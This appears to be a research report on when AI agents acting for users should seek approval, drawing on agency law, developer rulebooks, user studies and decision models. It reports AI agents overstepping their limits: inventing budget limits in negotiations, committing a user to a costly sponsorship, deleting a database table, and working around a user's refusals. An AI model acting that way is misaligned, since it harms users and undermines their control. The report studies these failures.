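Stricter rules apply when the human agent has something to gain. A relocation adviser who wants to take a commission from the removal firm needs the client's consent. Under section 8.06, that consent counts only if the adviser acts in good faith, discloses all material facts and deals fairly with the client. The consent must also cover either a specific transaction or a specified type of transaction that could be expected in the ordinary course of the work. A general instruction such as "do whatever you think best" would probably not cover a hidden commission.

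### How American lawyers divide decisions with clients

Lawyers have gone further than most human agents in writing down who makes which decisions. The American Bar Association publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which the states have adopted in varying forms. Under Rule 1.2, the client decides the objectives of the representation and whether to settle. In a criminal case, the client also decides what plea to enter, whether to give up a jury trial and whether to testify. Lawyers must consult the client about how to pursue the objectives, but may take any action the client has impliedly authorised.

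According to the official comments on that rule, clients normally defer to lawyers on technical, legal and tactical matters, while lawyers usually defer to clients on expense and harm to other people. A lawyer can therefore choose which precedent to cite, but should hesitate before spending heavily on an expert witness or humiliating the client's sister in cross-examination, even though both are means to winning.

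Rule 1.4 requires lawyers to keep clients reasonably informed and explain matters well enough for them to make informed decisions. When the other side offers a settlement, the lawyer must promptly tell the client its terms, unless the client has already said that such an offer would be acceptable or unacceptable, or has authorised the lawyer to accept or reject it. For decisions about means, whether the lawyer must consult the client first depends on how important the action is and how feasible it is to reach the client. A lawyer who has to respond to a surprise during a trial may act first and explain afterwards.

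Much of this carries over to the house move. Choosing the morning slot is a minor question of means. Cancelling the broadband is also a question of means, but it incurs an exit fee, and a lawyer would normally follow the client's wishes on expense. The fixed list of client decisions is harder to copy. Legal cases are similar enough that the profession could identify settlement, plea and testimony as the recurring decisions that matter most. A general-purpose AI agent might arrange a move one day and a funeral the next, and there is no agreed list for either.

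### When the lawyer may know better

*McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018) concerned whether a lawyer may admit a client's guilt over the client's objection. Robert McCoy faced the death penalty on charges of murdering his estranged wife's mother, stepfather and son. He insisted that he had been out of the state and that corrupt police had committed the murders. His lawyer, Larry English, thought the evidence against McCoy was overwhelming and that the only realistic way to save his life was to admit the killings and ask the jury for mercy. McCoy furiously objected and tried to dismiss English shortly before the trial, but the judge refused. English told the jury that his client had committed the three murders, and the jury sentenced McCoy to death.

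The US Supreme Court ordered a new trial by six votes to three. Justice Ginsburg, writing for the majority, left the management of a trial to the lawyer, including which arguments to make and which evidence to challenge. But she held that a defendant who expressly wants to maintain his innocence is choosing the objective of his defence. He may care more about not admitting to the murder of his family than about avoiding execution, or may think life in prison is not worth living. Because the lawyer had taken over a decision that belonged to McCoy, the majority did not require McCoy to show that he would otherwise have got a better result.

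The Court had reached a different result in *Florida v. Nixon* (2004). Joe Elton Nixon's lawyer explained to him several times that he planned to concede guilt, and Nixon neither agreed nor objected. The Court held that the lawyer could go ahead without express consent. Nixon's silence followed a clear explanation, so it is rather different from the silence of a user who was never asked or hasn't yet opened the message.

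The dissenting justices in *McCoy* pointed out that English had contested whether his client had the intent needed for first-degree murder, so in their view he had conceded part of the charge and not guilt itself. They thought the real question was whether a lawyer may concede one element of a crime against the client's wishes, which looks much more like a tactical decision. Their objection shows why it is hard to separate objectives from means. English saw the admission as a means of keeping McCoy alive, while McCoy saw refusing to make it as an objective in itself. No rule can classify such a decision without some information about what the client cares about. The choice between two removal firms is close to an objective for a user who wants the cheapest possible move, but a detail for one who mostly wants the week to be over.

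### Two separate reasons to ask

English's plan might have saved McCoy's life, but the decision was still not English's to make. Agency law treats everyday transactions similarly. The duty in section 8.09 has no exception for unauthorised acts that turn out well, although a client who has lost nothing may have little reason to sue. An agent therefore has two separate reasons to go back to the user. The user may not have authorised the act, however harmless it is, or the agent may have learned something material, even if the act is clearly authorised.

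The landlord's deduction shows that one of the two reasons can apply without the other. Suppose the landlord wants to keep $15 of a $1,500 deposit for a missing key. Most users wouldn't care about such a small sum, and the AI agent might correctly predict that the user would accept the deduction. But accepting it settles a claim to money, and the move can go ahead without it, so it is hard to call acceptance necessary or incidental to moving house. The lawyers' rules also support asking, since settlement is one of the few decisions they explicitly reserve for the client. The agent should ask, although it could reasonably save such a small question for the end of the day.

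Suppose the user has told the agent to accept any deduction under $200, and the landlord asks for $180 to replace a stained carpet. The agent has authority to accept, but while checking the tenancy documents it finds an email from last spring in which the landlord promised to replace the carpet anyway. The user probably set the $200 limit without remembering that email, and would want to see it before paying. If the agent checked only its authority, it would accept the deduction without showing the user the email. Nor can it check only whether a decision is important, because in the key example it would then have given up $15 without permission.

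A user can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. The act then takes effect as if the user had authorised it from the start. Under the Restatement, though, clients who ratify an act without knowing the material facts are not bound. An agent that reports "deposit settled, $1,320 returned" without mentioning the carpet email has not given the user a fair chance to approve.

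Under the doctrine of apparent authority, an unauthorised agreement can still bind the user if the landlord reasonably believed that the agent had authority and that belief is traceable to something the user said or did. A user who once wrote to the landlord "my assistant is dealing with everything to do with the move" could find it hard to undo the deal. The landlord would have a much weaker case if the only sign of authority came from the AI agent's own messages.

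### Does agency law fit AI agents?

American agency law does not currently count an AI system as an agent. Kolt quotes the Restatement's comment that computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", which makes them tools in law. The comment limits that description to "at present", and legal scholars disagree about whether it should still hold. Kolt mentions a possible compromise that treats agency as a matter of degree, so the case for applying its rules grows stronger as a system becomes more autonomous. Kolt leaves the question open and uses agency law to identify problems and possible principles, without claiming that it governs AI agents directly.

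Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, are more confident that existing law is adequate. American statutes already recognise contracts that "electronic agents" make without any human reviewing them. Gervais and Nay think the test is whether a person deployed the system with authority to make that type of transaction. People who delegate broadly have always borne the risk that a human agent would use the discretion in ways they regret, and Gervais and Nay see no reason to treat an AI agent differently. On their account, a vague instruction to negotiate the best available terms exposes the user to more risk than a specific one.

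They also tested how far AI agents go beyond their instructions in 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, with one agent acting for the buyer and another for the seller. The agents added contract terms that were not in their instructions and invented budget limits to win concessions. Every negotiation ended in a deal. The setting was artificial, but the result suggests a risk that users may not think of. Clients are generally responsible for false statements that a human agent makes within the scope of the job, so a user could be responsible for a lie that an AI agent told a removal firm about the budget.

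An agent with a broad mandate can make costly commitments without checking with its user. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and committed him to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (roughly $31,000). Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him from the event, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

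Yao argues that a general request to arrange access should not authorise a five-figure commitment, even though the sponsorship was a means to what Heyneman wanted. Yao compares the user to someone who hires an independent contractor, specifies the result but not the method, and so is generally not liable for wrongs the contractor commits in doing the work. If the software let the agent agree to payments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation, the developer or the company that deployed it may be liable. Gervais and Nay would leave more of the risk with the user. The contractor comparison works better for injuries to outsiders than for contracts, where the businessman's reasonable reliance also matters. But Yao's position has a practical advantage, because a developer can add a spending cap for everyone, while most users will not think of one until something goes wrong.

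### What is missing when the agent is a machine

A human agent who exceeds their authority may have to compensate the client and may lose their licence or reputation, so human agents have a selfish reason to ask when in doubt. An AI agent has no money or legal liability. Kolt finds it unclear how fines or imprisonment could deter a system that doesn't, by default, value money or freedom. Giving an AI agent its own financial interests could make things worse, because it would create the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to control. Punishing disloyalty also does little when an AI agent's problem is a lack of competence in an unfamiliar situation, as it often is.

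Someone else therefore has to pay for mistakes. Kolt suggests dividing liability among developers, deployers and users according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. For most consumer agents, that would place much of the liability on companies. Yao reports that a California law, AB 316, already prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability merely because the system acted autonomously. The law does not specify how to divide responsibility among them.

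Agency law assumes that clients can supervise a human agent to some extent and correct one who goes astray, but an AI agent may finish dozens of steps before its user looks at the screen. Kolt doesn't think human oversight alone can solve this problem, and warns that a second AI system used to monitor the first would have similar weaknesses.

The duty to pass on information is also difficult to apply to an opaque system. Section 8.11 depends on what human agents know or should know, and Kolt describes finding out what an AI agent "knows" as an open scientific question. The problem may be smaller for many ordinary decisions, because AI agents can keep detailed records of what they read and did. In the carpet example, a court could check whether the agent had opened the landlord's email. It would be harder to establish whether the agent had connected that email with the proposed deduction because,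 as Kolt notes, the reasoning an AI agent writes down may not reflect how it reached its decision.

Loyalty may be the most important difference between human and AI agents in deciding when to ask. Under section 2.02, human agents interpret unclear instructions in light of their duty to the client. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, points out that conversational AI currently owes its users no such duty and could favour an advertiser without the user's knowledge. Erickson proposes imposing one, if necessary on the companies that design and deploy the systems rather than on the software itself. Without this duty, an agent that chooses the removal firm without asking could be serving someone else's interests, and the user would have no reason to question the choice.

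Yao would require an agent to describe any high-risk act and get the user's confirmation before doing it. A user could relax that requirement by knowingly switching on an autonomous mode, and would then bear more of the responsibility, but this would not authorize every legally significant act. Yao notes that the approval systems in current coding agents mainly control technical risks, such as running a command or accessing the network. A system that sorts actions by tool would treat an email accepting the landlord's deduction the same as an email confirming the van.

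## Which features of a decision are reasons to ask?

The tool that an agent uses doesn't show how much an action matters, so the agent has to look at what the action does. Agency law and consent law together suggest a working test. The agent should escalate if either condition holds:

- the action falls outside what the user asked for or has since allowed; or
- the action would settle something that could change what the user would choose.

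The first condition comes from the rules on a human agent's authority, and the second from the medical and securities cases on what is material. "Could" needs to be limited to a substantial likelihood, the standard the US Supreme Court set in *TSC Industries*, because almost any detail might matter to somebody. This report joins the two conditions and applies them to software. The courts were writing for doctors, company managers and human agents, and no judge has approved the combination.

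An agent that compares removal firms, reads the broadband contract or drafts a reply to the landlord hasn't settled anything, however important the subject is, because the user is as free to choose as before. The second condition no longer applies once the user has made a decision knowing the relevant facts. Someone who has read about a $200 exit fee and replied "cancel it anyway" doesn't need to hear about the fee again.

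An agent can't observe either condition directly, so it has to rely on features of the decision, such as the sum at stake or whether anyone can undo the action. Most of these features appear in developers' rules, court decisions or studies of users. The counterexamples and the answers for the house move are illustrations and judgements that someone could reasonably dispute.

### What developers tell their models

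OpenAI expects its models to fill in the details of vague instructions while carefully controlling real-world side effects, according to its *Our approach to the Model Spec*. The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models, accepts that confirming every step of a task would be impractical. It instead requires the model and the user to share a "scope of autonomy", which covers the sub-goals the model may pursue, the side effects it may cause (such as money spent or data accessed), and when it must pause.

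In one of OpenAI's examples, a user planning a business trip to London gives the dates, asks for a hotel near Canary Wharf, and tells the model to book everything through a saved travel account. Before booking, the model restates the plan, says it will assume non-stop flights, proposes a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline, and asks whether to go ahead. This question can replace half a dozen later ones. Once the user agrees, the model must stay within the agreed scope even when going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest, much as a lawyer may not override a client's decision for the client's own good.

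Even within the scope, the model should avoid what OpenAI calls "bad surprises", meaning unexpected and lasting harms that the user might not have meant to allow. This criterion is close to materiality but narrower, because a user may also want to choose between two good outcomes, neither of which would be a bad surprise.

OpenAI replaced this version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two texts similar in philosophy and practice, but the rule on side effects has moved from the "root" level, which nobody can override, to a default that users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz is unhappy about this change. It is easy to defend when the side effects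 fall on the user's own money and files, since users should be able to decline questions about deleted files, but harder to defend when they fall on other people.

The new version also has an example that fits the second condition well. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German guide to the changes, describes an agent that pays bills automatically but asks first when a payee's bank details have changed. The user has authorised the payments, and the amount may be the same as every month, but a new account number can be a sign of fraud. An agent that checked only whether it was authorised to pay would still send the money.

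*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" these rules. The rulebook is therefore evidence of what the company thinks an agent should do, not of how its models behave.

Anthropic leaves more to the model than OpenAI does. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Anthropic's advice on when to ask is general, so Claude must largely judge for itself which choices matter. A model with good judgement could notice a reason to ask that nobody had listed, but users can't easily predict what it will raise with them.

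Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, ranks human control above completing a task. THE Journal reports in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* that a model must fail a task rather than work around a rule. If the user has forbidden the agent to share bank statements, and a letting agency's website won't accept an application without one, then under Microsoft's ranking the agent should leave the application unfinished and tell the user why.

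Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, propose a more mechanical rule, under which an agent pauses before its next tool call if it finds one of three gaps:

- **Specification gap:** the tool needs information that the user hasn't given. "Give Sarah a bonus" doesn't identify which Sarah or how much.
- **Verification gap:** the agent can't confirm something it is relying on, such as whether the previous step worked.
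- **Authority gap:** the next step would create a binding commitment or a high-impact change that the user hasn't explicitly approved.

An agent asks for information when it has a specification gap and for permission when it has an authority gap. A verification gap often needs no question, because the agent can run one limited check and involve a human only if the check fails. When the agent asks for permission, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want it to name the exact action and its key details, so that the user approves something concrete instead of clicking through a vague warning.

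They also recommend that the organisation deploying the agent decide, tool by tool, which actions count as high impact, because a model can misjudge what is sensitive or be persuaded to treat a risky step as routine. That makes the agent more predictable, but a rule for the email tool would treat a trivial message and a binding one the same way. The three gaps are also a poor fit for the case of the stained carpet that the landlord had promised to replace anyway. The agent has every fact that the payment tool requires, and no earlier step has gone wrong. Read strictly, the authority gap would cover the $180 payment, but only because it would cover every other payment under the user's $200 limit.

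### Whether the action is part of the job

Scope is the most direct evidence on the first condition, and users appear to care about it. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 67.3% said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task, and 81.3% said they were more likely to grant one with clearly bounded access. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, mostly with coding tools, and they may be less careful in practice than they report.

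Technical permissions are a poor guide to the scope of a task. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace, asked it to change one project, and found that it had changed others too. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite two failures from a catalogue by Microsoft's AI Red Team. One agent deleted an entire database table when someone asked it to "get rid of" a single record, and another dismissed an employee when a manager had wanted only advice about underperformance.

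A user's refusal also narrows what the agent may do, but it can be unclear by how much. Another of the interviewees had turned down several permission requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent stopped asking and continued the task another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether this respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users say whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach. If a user won't let the agent send a bank statement, copying the balance and salary into a web form probably defeats the point of the refusal. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's new rules forbid the model from getting around a prohibition through indirect action or by delegating the work.

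An agent can easily interpret the scope of a request too literally. Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a move and doesn't mention a parking permit for the removal van. The van can't stop outside without one, and the council charges $10, so buying it is incidental to the move. If the agent escalated every step that the request didn't name, it would ask the user about nearly all of them.

### How much the user could lose, and whether anyone can undo it

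The size of a possible loss matters because people usually want a say before they lose a lot, but how far the amount departs from what the user expects is a better guide. The first month's rent might be $1,800, but if the user has signed the lease and told the agent to pay what it requires, there is nothing left to decide. The $15 deduction for a missing key was much smaller and still needed permission. How large a loss justifies a question depends on how disruptive the interruption would be.

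An agent has more reason to ask before taking an action that can't be undone, because a report afterwards would come too late. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) observed this concern directly in *Assistant or Actor?*. Twenty computer-science undergraduates at Virginia Tech each completed five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The agent had to find a tuition deadline, draft and send an email to a professor, compare three internship offers, plan a two-day schedule, and check whether an assignment was ready to submit. After each task, the students rated the agent on several scales from 1 to 5.

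The students' wish for the agent to ask before acting was strongest for the email task, averaging 4.65 compared with 2.40 to 2.85 for the other four. Their trust was also lowest for that task, at 3.10 compared with 3.80 or more for the others. In their written comments, all 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview, even though the task was to draft *and send* the email. One student acknowledged having told the agent to send it but still thought the agent should have waited for someone to review the text.

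Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning that users think the agent did the work well but regret that it went beyond what they would have authorised. They conclude that users object to unauthorised actions more than to incorrect output. The study is better evidence that users object to unauthorised actions than it is for the comparison. The questionnaire had no scale for regret, and the experiment did not compare unauthorised actions with deliberately wrong outputs. The students also rated the email the least successful of the five results (3.70, against at least 4.30 for each of the others), so some of their unease may have been about its content. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, and the email went only to a test account.

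The students' reaction is easier to understand if "write to my professor and send it" authorises the agent to send a message but doesn't settle every sentence written in the student's name. Under the second condition, the wording can be material even when the student has authorised the agent to send the message.

The researchers also argue that irreversibility and visibility to outsiders mattered more than the stakes, because the students had little wish to be asked for approval on the assignment check, which carried the highest stakes. But in that task the agent only identified the right file, and the student still controlled the submission. The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several ways, but the comparison does suggest that high stakes alone aren't enough reason to ask when the agent hasn't settled anything. The internship comparison fits this too. The students were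 content to let the agent work unprompted on an important personal choice because they could ignore its advice.

Waiting can also be irreversible. If an agent waits for the user to get out of a meeting before booking the last van on moving day, another customer may take it. Some reversible actions are also worth asking about because the user is unlikely to notice them in time to undo them. For example, a 14-day cancellation period on an insurance policy doesn't help a user who first notices the charge a month later. OpenAI's 2025 rules partly allow for this by favoring actions that the model can undo itself over those that the user would have to undo.

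Often the agent can change the action instead of asking about it. When a user asks to get rid of old promotional emails, OpenAI has the model suggest archiving them, and show a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any. Some practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed reasoned similarly, and one relied on backups to make mistakes recoverable. In the survey, 69.2% of respondents were less likely to let an agent delete files, but only 23.4% would never allow it.

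### Who sees the action, and what they learn

An action that reaches another person can embarrass the user or start something the user didn't intend. In an example from OpenAI's 2025 rules, the model may advise a user who is in a difficult situation with a peer, but must never message the peer on its own initiative. But reaching another person isn't always enough reason to ask. "Thanks, see you at nine" can't be unsent once it reaches the removal firm, yet an agent that needed approval for such a message would save the user little work.

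Disclosing private data calls for more care. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% of respondents ruled out ever letting an agent see sensitive data, and 58.9% ruled it out for email or other personal information. They were mostly thinking of agents that write software, which seldom need someone's inbox, whereas an agent arranging a house move would need access that most of them ruled out. Letting an agent read a document is also different from letting it pass the document on.

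An agent should ask before passing on a user's information if the recipient doesn't clearly need it or the user wouldn't expect that recipient to have it. KIberblick explains that OpenAI's October 2026 rules require "contextual integrity", the idea that information appropriate in one setting may be out of place in another. If a user has told the model about her pregnancy, for example, a message it drafts to her colleagues must not reveal it. By the same principle, the agent can give a removal firm the user's address and phone number without asking, because the firm needs them and anyone who hires one expects to provide them.

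### Binding the user, and affecting other people

A contract can outlast the task and give someone else a claim against the user, as Sebastian Heyneman discovered when an agent committed him to a sponsorship in Davos. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian therefore treat every binding commitment made without explicit approval as an authority gap. That rule is too broad for everyday errands, because buying a roll of packing tape is also a contract. When deciding whether to ask, an agent should look for terms that an ordinary purchase doesn't have, such as a minimum period, automatic renewal, or a waiver of a right.

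Effects on third parties differ from the other features because the user's answer may not be enough. Users can accept risks to their own money and belongings, but they can't normally consent on behalf of a flatmate who paid half the deposit. If the landlord wants to keep $300 of it, the agent should ask the user and point out that the flatmate has to agree to give up any of their share. Similarly, a bank statement may show payments from friends or a former partner who never agreed to share anything with a letting agent. When the agent escalates decisions like these, it may ask the user to speak to the other person, or offer a version of the document with those names removed.

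Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the model should favour approaches that cause little disruption to users and non-users. This is a sensible default, but it doesn't settle when a third party has to agree. Almost every action affects someone. Choosing one removal firm disappoints the other, and the van may hold up a neighbour's car for ten minutes. An agent has a stronger reason to escalate when an action would take away something another person is entitled to, or expose them to a risk they wouldn't expect.

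### When the facts don't settle the choice

An agent can find out what two removal firms charge and how customers rate them, but those figures won't show how much this user would pay for a lower chance of broken plates. The judges in *Montgomery* left that kind of question to the patient.

OpenAI's new Model Spec, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, allows the model to consider how a user would react to consequences they have overlooked, and to raise those consequences with the user. For example, a user might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. But the model should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Agency law has a similar rule that an agent cannot substitute a prediction of consent for actual consent.

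Still, values enter into nearly every choice, including whether to wrap the glasses in paper or plastic. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the model should assume that users have roughly the preferences of an average, reasonable person, so that it can avoid trivial questions. An agent has good reason to ask about a choice that depends on values when sensible people would disagree about it and the difference is large enough for the user to care. Whether to give an elderly cat to a neighbour before moving to a smaller flat is such a choice, even if no money changes hands.

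### How small steps become a large decision

Suppose an agent handling a user's move can spend up to $50 at a time without asking. It buys boxes for $40, dust covers for $35, a week's storage for $45, a locksmith's visit for $48 and cleaning for $45. Each purchase is within the limit, but the user has spent $213 without deciding on any of the purchases.

The agent can address this by keeping a running total of what it has spent since the user last approved its spending. It should ask before any purchase that would take the total above a set limit, even if each purchase is far below that limit. With a limit of $150, the agent would ask before calling the locksmith, which would bring the total to $168. The total resets when the user answers. The limit has to reflect what the job normally costs, because sixty boxes at $2 each come to $120, which is an ordinary expense when moving house.

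Pieces of information that are harmless separately can be risky together, so an agent can't judge the risk by adding up the risk of each one. An agent might tell a removal firm the moving date on Monday, mention on Tuesday that the user will be away the night before, and explain on Wednesday where to find the spare key. Each answer is helpful, but from all three, a stranger would know when the house will be full of packed valuables and how to get in. The agent needs to consider everything the firm would know after each answer, much as *Canterbury* required doctors to consider a cluster of risks and *TSC Industries* looked at the total mix of information.

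Commitments can build up too. Suppose an agent organizing a house move provisionally books a van for the 14th, then ends the broadband on that date and arranges for a cleaner the day after. The user never chose the 14th, but changing it now means three phone calls and perhaps a fee. The van booking looked the least important because it was free to cancel, yet it set the date for the other two arrangements. The most useful time to ask about the date was before booking the van.

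Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe the same pattern in an agent's uncertainty. If the agent makes an unverified assumption at the second step, later steps build on it until the agent is acting on many unchecked inferences. For example, ten independent assumptions that are each 95% likely to be right have only about a 60% chance of all being right. An agent that checks its confidence one step at a time would miss this because it would see 95% at each step.

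Their argument concerns uncertainty. Extending it to money, information and commitments is an inference from the cases on combined risks. In all four, the agent should compare the situation after its next step with the one the user last approved. If it compares only with the previous step, the difference will always look small. An agent that runs someone's affairs for years can't keep one running total forever, so each task probably needs its own starting point. OpenAI's 2025 rules offer a convenient way to set one, because they require every scope of autonomy to include a time limit, after which the model stops until the user confirms a new scope.

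### The five decisions in the house move

The agent can choose the morning slot itself. Picking a time is part of booking a van, and the calendar should show whether the user is free. The agent should mention the time when it reports the booking. It would have a reason to ask if it didn't know when the user could collect the new keys, because a morning van might arrive at a locked door.

Whether better reviews are worth another $20 depends on the user's values, but the amount is too small to justify a separate question. Hiring any firm will probably cost several hundred dollars, though, and the user hasn't set a budget, so the agent needs to ask about the booking anyway. It can include both prices and a recommendation in the same message. If the user had already approved $600 for the van, the agent could pick the firm with better reviews and tell the user afterwards, unless it knew that money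 was tight.

The agent should ask before sending the bank statement. Letting agents often want proof of income, so the request is arguably part of the move, but the statement reveals far more than a salary and the user can't take it back. The agent should first check that the request comes from the letting agent. When it asks the user, it should state the recipient, the purpose and the months covered, and suggest hiding transactions that the letting agent doesn't need. If the user had sent the same statement last week and the attachment had failed to open, the agent could send it again without asking.

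The agent should also ask before cancelling the broadband, and the exit fee is only one reason. The user might prefer to transfer the contract to the new address, or a flatmate might be staying behind and need the connection. Asking only "Shall I cancel?" would hide these alternatives, so the agent should state the fee, the proposed end date and the cost of a transfer. If the contract had no exit fee, and the user had already said that the old flat would be empty and the new one had its own connection, the agent could cancel without asking and tell the user afterwards.

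The landlord's proposal has the most features that favour asking. Accepting it would settle a legal claim, probably for good, and might give away a flatmate's money. The agent can prepare the decision by finding the inventory and the photographs from the day the tenancy began, and checking how long the user has to reply. It can also tell the landlord that the user will respond by Friday, as long as the message doesn't hint at agreement.

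## When is asking worth the interruption?

In the house move, the agent should ask before cancelling the broadband but can pick the morning slot itself. Asking about the broadband could prevent a large loss, while asking about the slot would mostly waste the user's time. Decision theory makes this comparison explicit through the value of information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to Lindley (1956) and Howard (1966), and describes an agent's choice as whether reducing uncertainty before acting is worth an interruption, a delay or some other drawback.

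### A basic rule

A first version of the rule needs four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the user wants the action.
- *L* is the loss if the agent goes ahead and the user doesn't want it, compared with not acting.
- *c* is the cost of asking, including the user's time and any delay.
- *r* is the share of unwanted actions that the user would catch if the agent asked.

If the agent acts without asking, there is a 1 − *p* chance that the user doesn't want the action, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. If the agent asks, the user pays *c* whatever the answer is. The user also fails to catch a share 1 − *r* of the unwanted actions, so the expected loss is *c* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)*L*. Asking is better when

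*c* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)*L* < (1 − *p*)*L*.

Subtracting (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)*L* from both sides gives the rule:

***r*(1 − *p*)*L* > *c***

The left side is the average loss that asking would prevent. Suppose the agent is 97% sure that the user wants to cancel the broadband, an unwanted cancellation would cost $400 in exit fees and reconnection charges, and answering a question takes a dollar's worth of the user's time. If the user reads every question carefully, asking prevents an average loss of 3% of $400, or $12, so the agent should ask. The table shows the result of changing one or two of these numbers at a time.

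| Case | *p* | *L* | *r* | Loss prevented | *c* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband, careful user | 0.97 | $400 | 1 | $12.00 | $1 | Ask |
| Broadband, user who rarely reads questions | 0.97 | $400 | 0.05 | $0.60 | $1 | Act |
| Broadband, agent wrongly puts the loss at $20 | 0.97 | $20 | 1 | $0.60 | $1 | Act |
| Movers' slot, careful user | 0.97 | $10 | 1 | $0.30 | $1 | Act |

The agent is equally confident in all four cases, so a single confidence threshold would treat them alike. With a careful user, the agent should ask about the broadband unless it is more than 99.75% sure, but about the slot only if it is less than 90% sure.

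When the user rarely reads questions, the rule lets the agent go ahead because the user wouldn't notice the problem anyway, which is an uncomfortable result. The expected loss is $12 from acting and $12.40 from asking. Neither is good, so the agent should look for a better option, such as a question that starts with the exit fee. The user would only have to catch about one unwanted cancellation in twelve for the question to be worth a dollar. How many mistakes real users catch has to be measured, and it depends partly on how often the agent asks.

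The agent that estimates the loss at $20 acts without asking, even though its user reads every question. It may have overlooked the exit fee, and the formula can't correct that mistake, so the rule depends on how accurately the agent judges what is at stake.

Overconfidence is a problem too, especially when a lot is at stake. An agent that is 99.7% sure about the broadband should ask, while one that is 99.9% sure should act. In a thousand similar decisions, the first agent would be wrong three times and the second once. No user makes enough similar decisions to check which figure is right. If the possible loss were $4,000, the agent would have to be more than 99.975% sure to act, which would be even harder to check.

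### Acting, asking or doing nothing

The rule compares asking with acting, but the agent can also do nothing. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) compares all three options, using the example of LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft Outlook. Whenever the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It had learned to do this from about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to the calendar. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment.

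In Horvitz's model, each option has one score if the user has a given goal and another if the user doesn't. The program weights the two scores by their probabilities and picks the option with the highest expected score. Suppose that acting scores 1 if the user wants an appointment and 0 otherwise, that doing nothing scores the reverse, and that asking always scores 0.8 because it takes some of the user's attention. If *p* is the probability that the user wants an appointment, acting has an expected score of *p*, doing nothing has 1 − *p*, and asking has 0.8. The program should do nothing if *p* is below 20%, ask if it is between 20% and 80%, and act if it is above 80%. If the user is busy and asking scores only 0.6, the program should ask only if *p* is between 40% and 60%.

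These thresholds change with the situation. Horvitz noted that an unwanted calendar window is more annoying when the user is absorbed in another task, so the program should require a higher probability that the user wants one before opening it. A user in a hurry loses more if the program fails to help, which is a reason to act at a lower probability. LookOut also let users set the values or the two thresholds. It waited longer before offering help with long messages, because users wanted to finish reading. If the user didn't answer its question, it disappeared without acting.

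A wrong guess by LookOut did little harm because the user could edit or close the draft appointment before saving it, so one pair of thresholds could work for nearly everything it did. An agent with bank account access can cause losses of very different sizes, so it needs different thresholds for different actions.

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends Horvitz's approach to agents built on language models. It adds the option of assisting, which means giving the user a draft or suggestion to accept or reject. It also includes lost privacy and the work of undoing a mistake among the possible losses. With the landlord's deduction, the agent could assist by drafting a reply for the user to send.

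### Why an uncertain agent defers

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a machine would have a reason to let a human stop it. In the model, a robot whose only goal is to benefit a human is considering an action but is unsure how good or bad the human would find it. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. This last option is much the same as escalating.

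The broadband can serve as an example. Suppose cancelling is worth $30 to a user who wants it and costs $400 to one who doesn't. With *p* at 97%, the robot's options have these expected values:

- **Acting:** 0.97 × $30 − 0.03 × $400 = $17.10.
- **Switching off:** $0.
- **Proposing and waiting:** 0.97 × $30 = $29.10, because the user allows the cancellation only if it is wanted.

Waiting is worth $12 more than acting, the same as in the basic rule. The two models give the same result here because the simplest form of the off-switch game assumes that asking is free and that the human never makes a mistake.

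Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with such a human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for the human. If the robot is certain that the action is good, waiting has no advantage, and even a small chance of human error makes acting better. For example, if a user mistakenly refuses one wanted cancellation in twenty, a robot that is certain expects $28.50 from waiting and $30 from acting, so it acts. A robot that is only 97% sure should still wait, because mistaken refusals would cost about $1.46 on average, much less than the $12 benefit of waiting.

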